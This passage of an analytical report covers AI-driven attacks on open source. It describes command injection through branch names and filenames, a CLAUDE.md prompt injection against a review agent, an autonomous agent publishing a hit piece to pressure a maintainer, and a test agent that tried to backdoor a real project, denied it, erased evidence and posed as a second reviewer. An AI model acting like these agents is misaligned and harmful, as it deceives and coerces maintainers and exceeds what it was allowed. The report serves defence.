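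According to Sharma, hackerbot-claw stole this token on February 28 and used it 19 minutes later to deface the project's README. Other evidence suggests the token was stolen earlier. BoostSecurity Labs' *MegaGame10418* (2026) found that a throwaway account had exploited the same workflow shortly after midnight UTC on February 27, about five hours before hackerbot-claw's first attack on any project. Robert's *Trivy wiped out after a supply chain attack by an AI bot* (2026) reproduces a timeline from the maintainers' audit logs, which show unauthorised use of the token from noon on February 27. A Trivy maintainer concluded from the logs that both accounts probably belonged to the same attacker.

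The attacker used the token to do three things:

- publish two malicious versions of Trivy's VS Code extension on OpenVSX, on February 27 and 28;
- delete every release from 0.27.0 to 0.69.1, early on March 1;
- rename the repository, make it private and put an empty one in its place.

The extension launched up to five AI coding tools on a developer's machine, with their approval prompts turned off, and told them to collect and send out credentials. It was available for about 34 hours, and Cohen found no confirmed victims. Deleting the releases did more visible harm, because it broke every pipeline that downloaded Trivy from GitHub.

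According to the audit logs, all of this damage happened over about 36 hours, not within 45 minutes as Cohen says. The first malicious extension also appeared before the conspicuous account, hackerbot-claw, had opened any pull request against Trivy, so someone already had the token by then.

Aqua Security replaced its credentials on March 1 but missed some. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), on March 19 the attacker used credentials that were still valid to publish a malicious version of Trivy. The attacker also redirected nearly all the version tags of Trivy's GitHub action to code that stole secrets. More than 10,000 workflows refer to that action, according to BoostSecurity Labs' *20 Days Later* (2026). Cline had made a similar mistake with its npm token a month earlier. The March malware carried the name of a known criminal group, TeamPCP.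 Aqua Security's evidence doesn't show whether that group ran hackerbot-claw or got the credentials from whoever did.

### Branch names and filenames that became commands

Other targets pasted a name chosen by the contributor into a shell script. GitHub inserts the name before the shell starts, so the shell runs any part of the name that it reads as a command. Double quotes around the name don't prevent this. The usual fix is to pass the name in an environment variable, which the script can handle as data.

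At Datadog, the names of changed documentation files went into a script that any commenter could start. Hamsen and colleagues give the times in UTC for February 27:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:26:25 a.m. | The attacker opens a pull request with a command in a filename |
| 5:26:42 a.m. | The workflow runs the command, which fails |
| 5:26:58 a.m. | Datadog's AI-based system for reviewing code changes raises an alert |
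| 5:44:30 a.m. | The attacker opens a second pull request |
| 5:44:45 a.m. | The workflow runs the new command |
| 5:46:45 a.m. | The attacker pushes a harmless commit to a new branch |
| 4:28 p.m. | Datadog merges a fix |

Sharma says Datadog had a fix within nine hours, and many reports repeat that number. Cohen gives 12 hours and 37 minutes. According to Datadog's own timeline, the fix came 11 hours after the first pull request.

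The workflow's token could write to the repository, but organisation-wide rules limited what an attacker could do with it. These rules require a pull request for any change to a main branch, restrict who can change tags, and stop workflows from creating or approving pull requests. The job also had no critical secrets.

Microsoft's ai-discovery-agent project had a similar flaw. The attacker opened a pull request that changed a single character and put the command in the branch name. A step that should have taken milliseconds took more than two and a half minutes, which suggests that the command ran. Microsoft hasn't commented publicly.

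RustPython, a version of Python written in Rust, pasted the branch name into a command only when its automatic formatter found something to change. The attacker's first pull request needed no formatting. The second added a blank line, which triggered the command. The shell ran part of the injected command, but an encoding error kept the main payload from running.

### How many attacks succeeded

Sharma's article gives three different counts of the repositories where the attacker executed code: at least four, five, and at least six, out of seven. InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* (2026) reports five. Listing the evidence for each target explains most of the disagreement.

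| Target | Evidence that the attacker's code ran | Result |
|---|---|---|
| awesome-go | Confirmed by build logs | Stolen repository token |
| Akri | Confirmed by build logs | Code execution on the runner |
| Trivy | Confirmed by build and audit logs | Takeover of the repository |
| datadog-iac-scanner | Confirmed by Datadog | A harmless commit on a new branch |
| ai-discovery-agent | Likely, from a long delay | Unknown |
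| RustPython | Partial | The main payload failed |
| ambient-code | None | The AI reviewer refused |

Four successes are confirmed, a fifth is likely, and a sixth was partial. Sharma doesn't explain the three counts, but they fit counting only the confirmed successes, then adding the likely one, then the partial one. Sharma classed the Datadog attack as likely, and Datadog's later account confirmed it. The table leaves out an eighth target, Datadog's main agent repository, where the attacker tried only planted instructions.

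The planted instructions at ambient-code needed no outside server, although Sharma says every attack in the campaign depended on an unexpected network connection from a runner. StepSecurity, which published Sharma's article, sells a product that blocks such connections.

*Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026) is an independent advisory from OpenSSF, the Linux Foundation's security body, which had its own projects to protect, including Akri. Robinson confirms that the campaign was active and compromised several prominent projects, and describes the same workflow flaws. The advisory mostly recommends tighter workflow settings and doesn't mention prompt injection.

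### Why the planted instructions failed

The ambient-code project used Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, to review pull requests. Its workflow let anyone start the agent and fetched the contributor's files under the privileged trigger, so it was open to configuration-file injection. The attacker replaced the project's `CLAUDE.md` with instructions to edit the README, commit the change and post a comment approving the pull request. The agent recognised the attack, refused and warned the maintainers. Twelve minutes later, the attacker tried again, wording the instructions as an ordinary review policy, and the agent refused those too.

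The workflow also restricted the agent's tools to viewing pull requests, listing issues and posting comments. These limits would have blocked the edit and the commit even if the model had obeyed. Only the model's refusal prevented the false approval, because posting comments was the agent's job and the limits allowed it.

Sharma calls this refusal the only defence that held, but a triage agent in Datadog's main agent repository, also running on Claude, refused two instructions that the attacker had filed as issues. One was to label every open issue, and the other was to change the file that assigns code reviewers. Hamsen and colleagues found that a successful injection would not have exposed any sensitive secrets or let the attacker change the code.

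The attacks that worked didn't need an AI agent on the project's side. A shell runs any valid command it receives, so after finding a flawed workflow, the attacker only had to get the syntax right, and failed attempts had almost no consequences. A project that is considering an AI reviewer should fix these workflow flaws first.

The four refusals are weak evidence that AI agents are safe to expose to public contributions. They came from two deployments of one company's models, and three of the four texts were barely disguised as legitimate. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the version before the one deployed at ambient-code, followed planted instruction files when Isbarov and colleagues tested it. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts has a 21.7% chance of a successful injection against Claude Opus 4.6, and a 40.7% chance against Sonnet 4.5.

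### How autonomous hackerbot-claw was

Hackerbot-claw's own profile described it as an autonomous agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. According to SC Media, the account also claimed to have scanned nearly 47,391 repositories.

Cohen, of the security company Pillar Security, examined the account's public traces and found signs of both a machine and a person. In one case, the account pushed its first change 11 seconds after copying a repository. But someone had also started 10 of the 69 runs of the profile's update job by hand, in sessions that fit one person's working hours. After the Trivy theft, the account began updating its public scoreboard every five hours instead of every 30 minutes, apparently to attract less attention.

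Cohen concludes that a person chose the targets and techniques and used a language model to carry out the attacks. That is plausible, though the timing is better evidence of automation than of AI, since an ordinary script can also copy a repository and push a prepared change in 11 seconds. Whether the attacker used AI makes little difference to a maintainer, because the same workflow changes would stop a person, a script or an agent.

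### An agent that attacked a maintainer's reputation

An automated account can also pressure the people who decide what to merge. In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun, which also used the name MJ Rathbun, proposed a small performance improvement to matplotlib, Python's most widely used plotting library. It was responding to an issue labelled as suitable for newcomers (Willison, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, 2026). Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request, explaining that matplotlib requires a human who can show that they understand the change (quoted in Daring Fireball, *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece*, 2026).

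The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing Shambaugh of prejudice and linked to it from the pull request. The post was an attempt to shame a named volunteer into accepting code and exploited no technical flaw.

Shambaugh later reconstructed the account's activity in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the post eight hours into that stretch. Shambaugh takes this as good evidence that it was acting autonomously when it published the post. The pattern shows that software was doing the posting, but not whether someone had told it to retaliate, which Shambaugh says remained unclear.

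The agent's operator then came forward anonymously. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator ran the agent on OpenClaw, switched between models from several companies, and called the project a social experiment. The operator apologised and denied commissioning the post or reading it before publication (The Decoder), but this denial is hard to check because the operator is anonymous. The operator also left the agent running for six days after the post appeared and, according to The Shamblog, did not explain why.

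Shambaugh was unusually well prepared because he already knew how such agents worked, recognised the author as one, and had time to publish a reply the same day. A maintainer without those advantages might reasonably have feared that the author was an obsessive person. Projects can reduce the pressure on individuals by closing such pull requests in the project's name, with a link to a written policy, and by having someone other than the target answer any attack.

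### A backdoor attempt during a government test

In July 2026, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open source project during a test by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The test measured how well several models could solve a hacking exercise on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the model companies' filters against hacking. Neither of the two models involved in the incident was publicly available in that configuration.

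In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most of the 19 came from one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent, so the totals don't measure how often either model behaves this way.

That agent opened a pull request containing malicious code, researched the project's maintainers and created false identities to press for approval. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the effort lasted 34 hours and the pull request included a working bug fix as cover. When a bystander warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it, removed the evidence from the branch's history, and used a second account to say it had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. The maintainer refused the change, and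 AISI found no resulting harm.

The project had no connection to the exercise. Its name happened to match a keyword in the simulated network, and the agent wrongly reasoned that compromising it would help solve the task. A small project therefore can't assume it is too obscure to be targeted.

AISI doesn't know how likely this behaviour is elsewhere, or when the agent understood that its actions were real. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules, and nobody had told it not to deceive people. But in other runs, agents acted this way even though they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI also says that in several cases the outcome was close and depended on people being alert.

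### Signs to check, and how weak they are

| Sign | Where it appeared | Why it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| A new account | hackerbot-claw was a week old when it began | Many attackers use old accounts, and many honest newcomers have new ones |
| An open statement that the account is an AI | hackerbot-claw | An attacker can leave it out |
| Very fast or round-the-clock activity | hackerbot-claw, MJ Rathbun | Harmless bots show it too, and one pull request doesn't reveal it |
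| Shell punctuation in a branch name or filename | Microsoft, Datadog, RustPython | Rarely innocent, but the attack on Trivy used an ordinary-looking branch name |
| A small change that also touches scripts, workflow steps or agent instructions | Akri, Trivy, ambient-code | Honest contributors edit these files too |
| An unknown account vouching for the change | The AISI test | Real users also comment on changes they want |

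Account age is the easiest sign to check, but it is one of the least useful. The median account behind the attacks in the census was 2.8 years old, and attackers can buy or steal old accounts. During Trivy's second incident, 47 accounts posted generic praise in the public discussion within 12 seconds, and BoostSecurity Labs found that two-thirds of them were more than two years old. A rule against new accounts would have stopped hackerbot-claw, but it would also turn away many people reporting their first bug.

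Treating an open statement of AI use as a warning could backfire, because contributors who now disclose it would have a reason to stop.

Maintainers can judge a change better by its content than by the account that submitted it. They can require a trusted person's review for any change to workflow files, the scripts that workflows run, or agent instruction files, whoever submits it. Even a detailed endorsement should carry no weight if it comes from an account with no history in the project. If someone warns that a change is malicious, a maintainer should look at every version of the branch, since the author may have rewritten it after the warning.

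These checks don't help if a workflow runs before anyone makes them. Datadog's system raised an alert 33 seconds after the first malicious pull request opened, faster than any volunteer could, but the workflow had run the attacker's command 16 seconds before the alert. That command happened to fail, and another succeeded 18 minutes later. Switching off the workflow in that time would have stopped the second command.

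## Measuring the review load from machine-generated contributions

Few outside contributors behave like hackerbot-claw. Maintainers much more often receive code and reports generated with a language model and submitted with little checking, which many maintainers call AI slop. The volume matters for security because it gives projects a reason to let agents sort and review contributions, which exposes those agents to text written by strangers.

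Nakibly and Babo counted 18.9 million new public issues and pull requests on GitHub in June 2026 and 29.4 million in September, a rise of 55%. The count doesn't separate human authors from machines. It also includes everything people and their agents file in their own repositories, where no volunteer has to review it, so it can't be used to tell how much of the growth reaches maintainers.

### Pull requests that maintainers flagged as slop

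Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, relied on maintainers' judgments to identify AI slop. They searched 10,000 popular, mature repositories for pull requests whose title or label contained a term such as "slop" or "AI spam". After removing false matches by hand, they had 1,786 pull requests from 76 repositories. Of these, 62 were opened in January 2026 and 342 in May, and the monthly number stayed near that level until the data end in July.

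Two repositories account for about 42% of the total. Hugging Face's Transformers, a library for running AI models, had 454, and Click, a Python toolkit for command-line programs, had 291. Half of the 76 repositories had four or fewer.

The median flagged pull request changed 37 lines in two files. Maintainers merged only 11 of the 1,786 and closed half of the rejected ones within about six hours. The flagged pull requests came from 1,074 accounts, so blocking each account after its first would have prevented at most 712 pull requests (40%), even if all 76 projects had shared a block list. Contributors disclosed AI use from the start in 13.9% of cases, and only after a maintainer asked in another 1.6%.

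Raskin and colleagues treat their count as a lower bound. The search finds a pull request only if someone renamed or labeled it using one of a few words. It misses bad pull requests that maintainers just closed or merged without noticing the problem. Seven of the flagged pull requests disappeared from GitHub between the search and the manual analysis, so others had probably disappeared before the search. The count also leaves out issues.

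Some errors instead inflate the count. A beginner's clumsy work can look generated, and authors protested in 4.1% of cases. The term "AI slop" also became more popular over the same period, so the increase from 62 to 342 may partly reflect more labelling.

The table shows the most common reasons maintainers gave, plus the rare suspicion of malice. One pull request can have several reasons.

| Maintainer's reason | Pull requests |
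|---|---|
| None stated | 439 |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 |
| The changes made no sense | 122 |
| It looked AI-generated | 117 |
| The changes added nothing of value | 92 |
| Ignored the contribution guidelines | 88 |
| The author's profile | 82 |
| Duplicated another open pull request | 76 |
| Too little proof of testing | 67 |
| The fix was wrong | 64 |
| Possibly malicious | 3 |

In their table, Raskin and colleagues count 439 pull requests that got no explanation, about a quarter of the total, although they write that most got none. Transformers and Click accounted for 339 of the 439. Maintainers suspected malicious code in only three cases, but an attack that fooled them would not be in the data.

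### Changes across 294 large projects

Counting labels works only for projects that use them. Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, instead compared the total activity of 294 widely used repositories in 2025 with a statistical forecast based on the weekly pattern of 2023 and 2024. They attributed the difference to AI.

| Contributors | Pull requests per week, compared with forecast | Share merged, compared with forecast |
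|---|---|---|
| All | +520 (+6.8%) | −1.1% |
| Recurring | +497 (+6.9%) | −3.5% |
| One-time | +25 (+5.8%) | −18.2% |

The increase averaged fewer than two pull requests per repository per week, but it varied widely between repositories. Kibana, Elastic's data dashboard, went from 364 pull requests a week in 2024 to 545 in 2025.

About 95% of the extra pull requests came from recurring contributors, contrary to the common view that most come from people passing through. Some of these recurring contributors probably work for the companies behind the projects. Success rates fell most for one-time contributors, who submitted exactly one pull request or issue to a repository. The estimates imply that maintainers merged about 40% of their pull requests, compared with a forecast of about half.

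These figures are rough. The three merge estimates are hard to reconcile because the overall share fell by less than the share in either group, even though the mix of contributors barely changed. The study also had no comparison group, so its estimates of AI's effect include the effects of anything else that changed in 2025. It excluded accounts whose names marked them as bots, which removed some agents that post under their own names.

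Issues fell by 8%, although Afroz and colleagues had predicted a rise. As a check, they also ran the model with a false start date of January 2024 and got an "effect" on issues there too. The issue results are therefore too unreliable to use.

### Who pays for the checking

*AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) describes the problem as a tragedy of the commons. In Garrett Hardin's example, each herder gains by adding cattle to a shared pasture, but overgrazing harms them all. In open source, the shared resource is reviewers' time. A contributor can get a longer public record, or a chance at a reward, with a few minutes' work, but someone else has to check whether the code is right. Better models may shorten each review, but as long as a person has to check every contribution, total review time still grows with the number submitted.

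Hardin's tragedy of the commons explains the incentives well but doesn't measure the damage. Much of the evidence comes from an earlier study, *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, 2026), which analysed 1,154 Reddit and Hacker News posts from threads in which developers used the phrase "AI slop". People who use that phrase are usually complaining, so the sample probably overrepresents complaints. Maintainers can also close a pull request without a full review, an option that Hardin's herders had no equivalent of.

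Measured differences in review effort are smaller than the complaints suggest. Zhong and colleagues analyzed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code (cited in Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026, *Who Pays the Review Cost?*). The number of rounds doesn't show how long each one took, and contributions that maintainers close without discussion add no rounds to the count.

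Reviewers also say they have become stricter. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam et al., 2026) reports a survey of 239 practitioners from 31 countries, in which 61.1% required more evidence for AI-written pull requests than for human-written ones. If doubts remained, 19.4% would block a human-written pull request and 43.9% an AI-written one. If these self-reports are accurate, part of the fall in merge rates reflects tougher reviewing, which may be hurting honest newcomers.

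### Many agent-written pull requests are useful

*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) examined 9,799 closed pull requests written by agents, all with at least one human comment. Projects merged 6,179, or 63%. In a sample of 353 rejected pull requests, only 35.7% showed a clear failure by the agent, such as a failing test. A further 31.2% were rejected for process reasons, such as duplication or inactivity, and 33.1% had no visible reason. Reviewers had to give feedback or add their own commits in 15.4% of 364 sampled merged pull requests.

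*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) found a higher merge rate in an overlapping dataset. The 489 popular Python repositories it studied had merged 7,293 of 9,428 agent-written pull requests, or 77%. Much of that is due to OpenAI's Codex, which had 90% of its pull requests merged, compared with 55% for the other four agents combined. Among 2,275 merged pull requests from agents and 2,275 from humans, the agents' code was about as likely as human code to introduce bugs, or slightly less so.

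The merge rates of 63% and 77% are compatible with the rate below 1% that Raskin and colleagues found, because the samples differ. Raskin and colleagues sampled pull requests that maintainers had already judged to be bad, so almost none could have succeeded. The other two studies selected pull requests in which the agent was identifiable, for example from a branch name, regardless of who had started it. Some were probably started by the project's own developers, who know what the project needs. A maintainer therefore can't use the 63% or 77% rate to predict the quality of work from a stranger with an agent.

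### Security reports that are true but still need work

The curl project's experience shows that better AI can increase the review load. curl is a tool and library for internet transfers, with an estimated 30 billion installations. The project's first problem was false reports. It paid for reported flaws through a bug bounty, and according to Afroz and colleagues, the share of valid submissions fell from about one in six to one in 20 or 30. curl ended the bounty on February 1, 2026, but Stenberg's *Daniel's week* for February 12, 2026 mentions that some slop still arrived.

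Even then, some AI-assisted reports were valuable. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, described a typical mixture in *Daniel's week* for December 13, 2025. Of six reports that week, two were clearly slop and one was a real problem. AI-powered tools had found all three vulnerabilities that curl was preparing to publish.

Stenberg's *Daniel's week* for April 11, 2026 said that curl was receiving reports at a little over twice the 2025 rate, and described their quality as high. Handling them left maintainers little time for anything else. curl stopped taking vulnerability reports for all of July, and Stenberg (2026) recalls in *What the bliss taught us* that maintainers could then return to waiting pull requests and neglected parts of the code. A later post, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced that the October release would fix 22 vulnerabilities.

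Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that searches open source projects for flaws, gives a clearer breakdown because all its findings arrived together. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, sorted the 45 vulnerabilities it reported on November 5:

| curl's verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The incorrect report recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Some of the other 41 useful findings came with a nearly correct patch, but more often a person had to read a long report and write the fix. When Stenberg published the results, 11 of the bugs were still open. Few users would have encountered most of these problems, and Stenberg may reconsider curl's participation if the findings remain this minor.

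In September, the same service had also found a much more serious flaw that could have let a malicious server run code on the machine of someone uploading a file to it. A project that ignored AI-written reports would have missed that flaw.

Stenberg says that false reports have practically disappeared since spring 2026, and that a high volume of accurate ones is much harder to handle. For example, if a maintainer needs 20 minutes to dismiss a false report and four hours to confirm, fix and document a real flaw, one real report takes as long as 12 false ones. A filter that removes only false reports would do little for a project that receives mostly accurate ones.

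Accurate reports can also waste time, because many are repetitive and hundreds of lines long. Because the problems are real, Stenberg doesn't call these reports slop, but Baltes and colleagues apply the word to the padding. Duplicates also take up time. Baltes and colleagues cite Linus Torvalds, who said that the Linux kernel's security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people ran the same tools and reported the same bugs.

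### How the load leads to exposed agents

The review load becomes a security problem if it leads a project to automate triage or review with an agent that then reads hostile text. Researchers have documented the load and the risk of agents reading hostile text much better than they have documented whether the load leads projects to automate.

| Step | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-generated contributions add work | curl's reports and the flagged pull requests | Documented in some projects, inferred for GitHub as a whole |
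| The extra work leads projects to install AI agents | Survey answers about future plans, and bots that close pull requests | Mostly inferred |
| The agents read outsiders' text | Published workflows and live tests | Documented |
| Attackers write for those agents | 24 of the 43 attacks in the census, and the planted issue at Cline | Documented |
| Overloaded maintainers give agents broader permissions or check them less | None | Inferred |

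The second step has the weakest evidence relative to its importance. In Afroz and colleagues' survey of 229 practitioners, 48% said their project was likely to use AI reviewers as a first filter, and 39% said it was unlikely to. These answers are about intentions, and nobody has checked what the projects did afterwards.

Raskin and colleagues found that bots flagged or closed 119 of the pull requests in their data. CodeRabbit, an AI review service, accounted for about two of these. GitHub workflows, which may or may not use a language model, handled most of the rest. The bots' most common reason was a breach of the contribution guidelines, usually an incomplete template, which an ordinary script can detect.

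Rahman and colleagues also cite a study by Duma and colleagues in which automated agents did a substantial part of the reviewing on AI-written pull requests. This finding doesn't establish that projects used the agents because human reviewers were overloaded. The attacks on triage agents in the census don't establish it either, because large technology companies owned all the targets and may have used agents for reasons other than exhausted volunteers.

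AI review may not reduce the load. Baltes and colleagues point out that someone has to verify a review tool's comments, which adds work if checking them takes longer than reviewing the change without the tool. A project could then take on the risk of prompt injection without saving any time.

curl's latest change creates another possible route. Since October 26, 2026, it has asked researchers to file reports of low and medium severity as public GitHub issues, so that more people can help. These issues contain long, mostly AI-written text from strangers, often with code that reproduces the flaw. curl's maintainers decide on the severity themselves. A project that gave that job to an agent would face the risk described earlier for setup instructions, because the agent would have to run a stranger's code.

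Before installing an agent, maintainers can sort a month of rejected contributions by reason. If most had an empty template, failed the build or lacked a required test, a fixed script can return such contributions to their authors. The script won't follow an instruction hidden in an issue, but it still has to treat titles and branch names as data.

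## Choosing a contribution policy

Projects have also responded to the extra work by restricting what they accept and from whom. Many now have a written AI policy, and GitHub has added settings that limit outsiders' pull requests and issues. Maintainers adopt these measures mainly to save reviewers' time. A measure that saves time may still do nothing to keep planted instructions away from an agent, so a project has to judge it against both aims.

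### What written policies require

*AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) found AI policies in 118 of 1,000 popular GitHub repositories. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) extended the search to 2,000 repositories and 36 well-known projects and organisations, and analysed 281 policies.

| What the policy does | Share of 281 policies |
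|---|---|
| Permits or encourages AI-assisted code | 83.3% |
| Forbids AI-assisted code | 14.9% |
| Requires a high level of human involvement | 67.3% |
| Requires contributors to disclose AI use | 48.8% |
| Holds the human contributor accountable | 43.4% |
| Covers issues, bugs or security reports | 31.3% |

Researchers found a policy in only 245 of 2,000 popular repositories. Bans on AI-generated contributions are also rarer than the public argument suggests. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) cites a tracker that listed 221 large projects in November, of which 24 had a ban.

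In the earlier study, 78% of policies allowed AI, and Hora and colleagues see no move towards restriction since then. The comparison is weak evidence either way, because the second sample is larger and was chosen differently, and the first study's remaining 22% included policies that only discourage AI, such as Mastodon's.

### Bans

In 2026, the open source game engine Godot announced one of the stricter policies. The project already bans accounts that use autonomous agents or submit "vibe-coded" work, written by a model with little human checking. The announced rules require contributors to write all substantial code themselves. They may use AI only for chores such as code completion, and they must disclose that use. They may not use AI-generated text when talking to maintainers, except to translate something they wrote.

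Godot's main argument is that its volunteer reviewers put up with tedious work partly because their comments may train a future maintainer. A model doesn't learn from comments on a pull request, so reviewers who suspect their feedback will go to a model have less reason to write it.

Members of Codeberg, a nonprofit code host, voted 358 to 144 to prohibit "vibe-coded" projects. The rule concerns which projects Codeberg hosts, so Raskin and colleagues' description of it as a ban on generated contributions is too broad. Codeberg's informal guidelines spare maintainers who accepted generated contributions, as long as the project doesn't otherwise rely heavily on AI. A maintainer on Codeberg who wants to refuse AI-assisted pull requests therefore still has to write that policy, though Codeberg may then act against users who violate it.

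Codeberg's reasons also differ from Godot's. They include storage and computing costs and, according to Linuxiac's *Codeberg Git Hosting Platform Bans Projects Mostly Written by Generative AI*, unresolved copyright questions. SourceHut (2026), another code host, cited similar resource concerns when it announced changes to its terms in August.

### Disclosure and human involvement

Ghostty, a terminal program, allows AI-assisted contributions but requires contributors to name the tool and say how much of the work it did. Contributors must be able to explain their changes without an AI's help. They may use AI to write issues, but a person has to review and edit the text first, because models tend to add unnecessary words.

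According to a summary on daily.dev, the Linux kernel, Fedora and LLVM (a set of tools for building compilers) have all settled on the same form of disclosure, an `Assisted-by` line that the contributor adds at the end of the commit message. This keeps the record in the project's history. Hora and colleagues, however, found no common convention across projects. Where policies specify a place for the disclosure, it is the pull request description in 64.7% of cases and the commit message in 26.7%. Some projects forbid the `Co-authored-by` line that certain agents add by default, so a contributor who follows one project's rule can break another's.

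Policies are often vague about when contributors must disclose AI use. Hora and Robbes found several that require disclosure only for "significant" or "meaningful" use, terms that a contributor and a reviewer may interpret differently. The agent project picoclaw avoids this by asking every contributor to choose one of three levels, from fully AI-generated to mostly human-written.

Disclosure can help a reviewer decide what to check. It offers no protection against someone who lies, and an attacker has every reason to.

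### GitHub's limits on outsiders

GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026) announced two settings in February, and GitHub added a cap and a restriction on issues in June.

| Date in 2026 | What maintainers can do | What an outsider can still do |
|---|---|---|
| February 13 | Turn off pull requests, or limit them to collaborators | Open issues and comment on them |
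| June 17 | Cap the number of pull requests each outsider has open at once | Open pull requests up to the cap, plus drafts |
| June 29 | Limit new issues to collaborators | Comment on existing issues |

Turning off pull requests also hides existing ones, so the setting suits a read-only copy of a project better than an active project. According to Hora and Robbes, two popular projects, the Git tool lazygit and the server package PocketBase, no longer accept pull requests.

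The cap applies to people without write access. Someone who reaches it must close a pull request, or have one merged, before opening another (GitHub, 2026). Maintainers can exempt trusted contributors by adding them to a bypass list, and since August they can set one cap for a whole organisation (GitHub, *Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026). Chiang reports that since October 28, projects can also automatically exempt people whose accounts are old enough or who have already had enough work merged into the project.

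GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* quotes Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, a package manager, whose problem was enthusiastic users submitting many pull requests that need nearly the same review. A per-user cap suits that problem well. It helps much less when many people each submit one bad pull request, which is the more common pattern in the data on AI slop. The median author in that data had only one flagged pull request, although one author had 52.

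The cap does almost nothing to prevent injection, because an attacker needs only one pull request. Drafts don't count towards the cap, and a new draft starts a project's pull request workflows unless the maintainer has excluded drafts. An attacker who wants several attempts can also close each pull request before opening the next.

Limiting pull requests to collaborators is more effective, because strangers can't then use a pull request to show an instruction file to a review agent. But issues stay open, and Nakibly and Babo found 39 of their 43 attacks there. Gaps in their pull request data somewhat inflate that share. Without the 11 bait issues, it is still 28 of 32. A project that limits pull requests but runs a triage agent on every new issue therefore leaves the more common route open.

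A maintainer can close the other one with the June 29 setting, which stops people without write access from creating issues anywhere in the repository, including from a comment or through Copilot (GitHub, 2026). GitHub later extended permission to people with the triage role, who help sort issues but can't change code (*Triage role can bypass issue creation restrictions*, 2026). In the census, 29 of the 43 attacks came from accounts with no association with the project, and restricting both issues and pull requests would have blocked all 29. An agent that responds to comments would remain exposed, because strangers can still comment on open issues.

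### Vouching and rules for newcomers

Some projects decide case by case whom to let in. Mitchell Hashimoto, who created Ghostty, wrote Vouch, a system in which a trusted maintainer has to vouch for people before they can take part. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* describes Vouch as an experimental addition to a long line of trust systems that includes the Linux kernel's sign-offs. It also reports that Ghostty is moving towards contributions by invitation, with a discussion before any code.

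Under Godot's milder rule, people with three or fewer merged pull requests will need a maintainer's permission before they submit a new feature or a significant restructuring of the code. They can still fix bugs and improve documentation, which lets them learn the code and meet the maintainers before they attempt anything large.

Godot's rule should spare reviewers some of the most time-consuming reviews, but it would stop few attacks. A contribution that fixes a one-line bug can include a malicious instruction file as easily as one that adds a feature, and the agent in the British government test described earlier used a working bug fix as cover.

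Vouching could reduce injection risk considerably, but the review agent's workflow has to check the vouching list before it calls the model. If a bot only closes an unvouched pull request after it opens, the same event may already have started the agent, which then reads the text anyway. With that check in place, vouching works like the author filter described earlier, which stopped all nine attacks in the tests by Isbarov and colleagues.

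Any system of trusted accounts fails if a trusted person turns hostile or loses control of an account. Chiang points out that the malicious releases in two well-known attacks, the xz compression tool backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm, came from developer accounts that projects already trusted. Automatically exempting people with merged work carries a small version of this risk. When the maintainers of GRASS, a mapping program, set their pull request cap, Choinière left the bypass list empty so that the cap would still apply if someone hijacked a close contributor's account (Choinière, 2026, *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*).

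Chiang goes further and argues that supply chain attacks come mostly through trusted accounts or people, so restrictions on outsiders address the volume of contributions but not the problem of trust. This may well be right for malicious releases. It doesn't hold for attacks on agents, because an agent gives strangers some of the power that once required a trusted account. Strangers wrote most of the known examples of these attacks.

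### Hidden instructions written by maintainers

A few maintainers plant instructions of their own to expose contributors who submit an agent's work without reading it. The template line requesting robot emojis, mentioned earlier, is one example. A person filling in the form on GitHub might delete or ignore the line, but an agent may obey it and so identify itself. More often, projects ask agents to name their tool and model.

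Such a request can also be public. The maintainers of Terraform, a tool for managing cloud infrastructure, ask agents in the project's contribution guidelines to identify themselves in the pull request's title "for expedited processing", as quoted by Hora and Robbes. The wording doesn't make clear whether the pull request will be reviewed sooner or just rejected sooner.

Traps are cheap, and a maintainer who catches an agent with one has better evidence than a feeling that the text looks generated. They have several weaknesses, though:

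- They work only on agents that obey hidden text. Vendors are training models to resist such text and sometimes strip it out before the model sees it, so a trap should catch fewer agents as security improves.
- They don't catch attackers, who can read the template and leave out the emojis.
- They can catch the wrong people. A contributor who uses an agent with the project's permission, and has checked the work, may still submit the telltale phrase.
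- They make hidden instructions a normal part of the project. The project's own review agent may read the trap in each pull request, and any filter for hidden text needs an exception for it.

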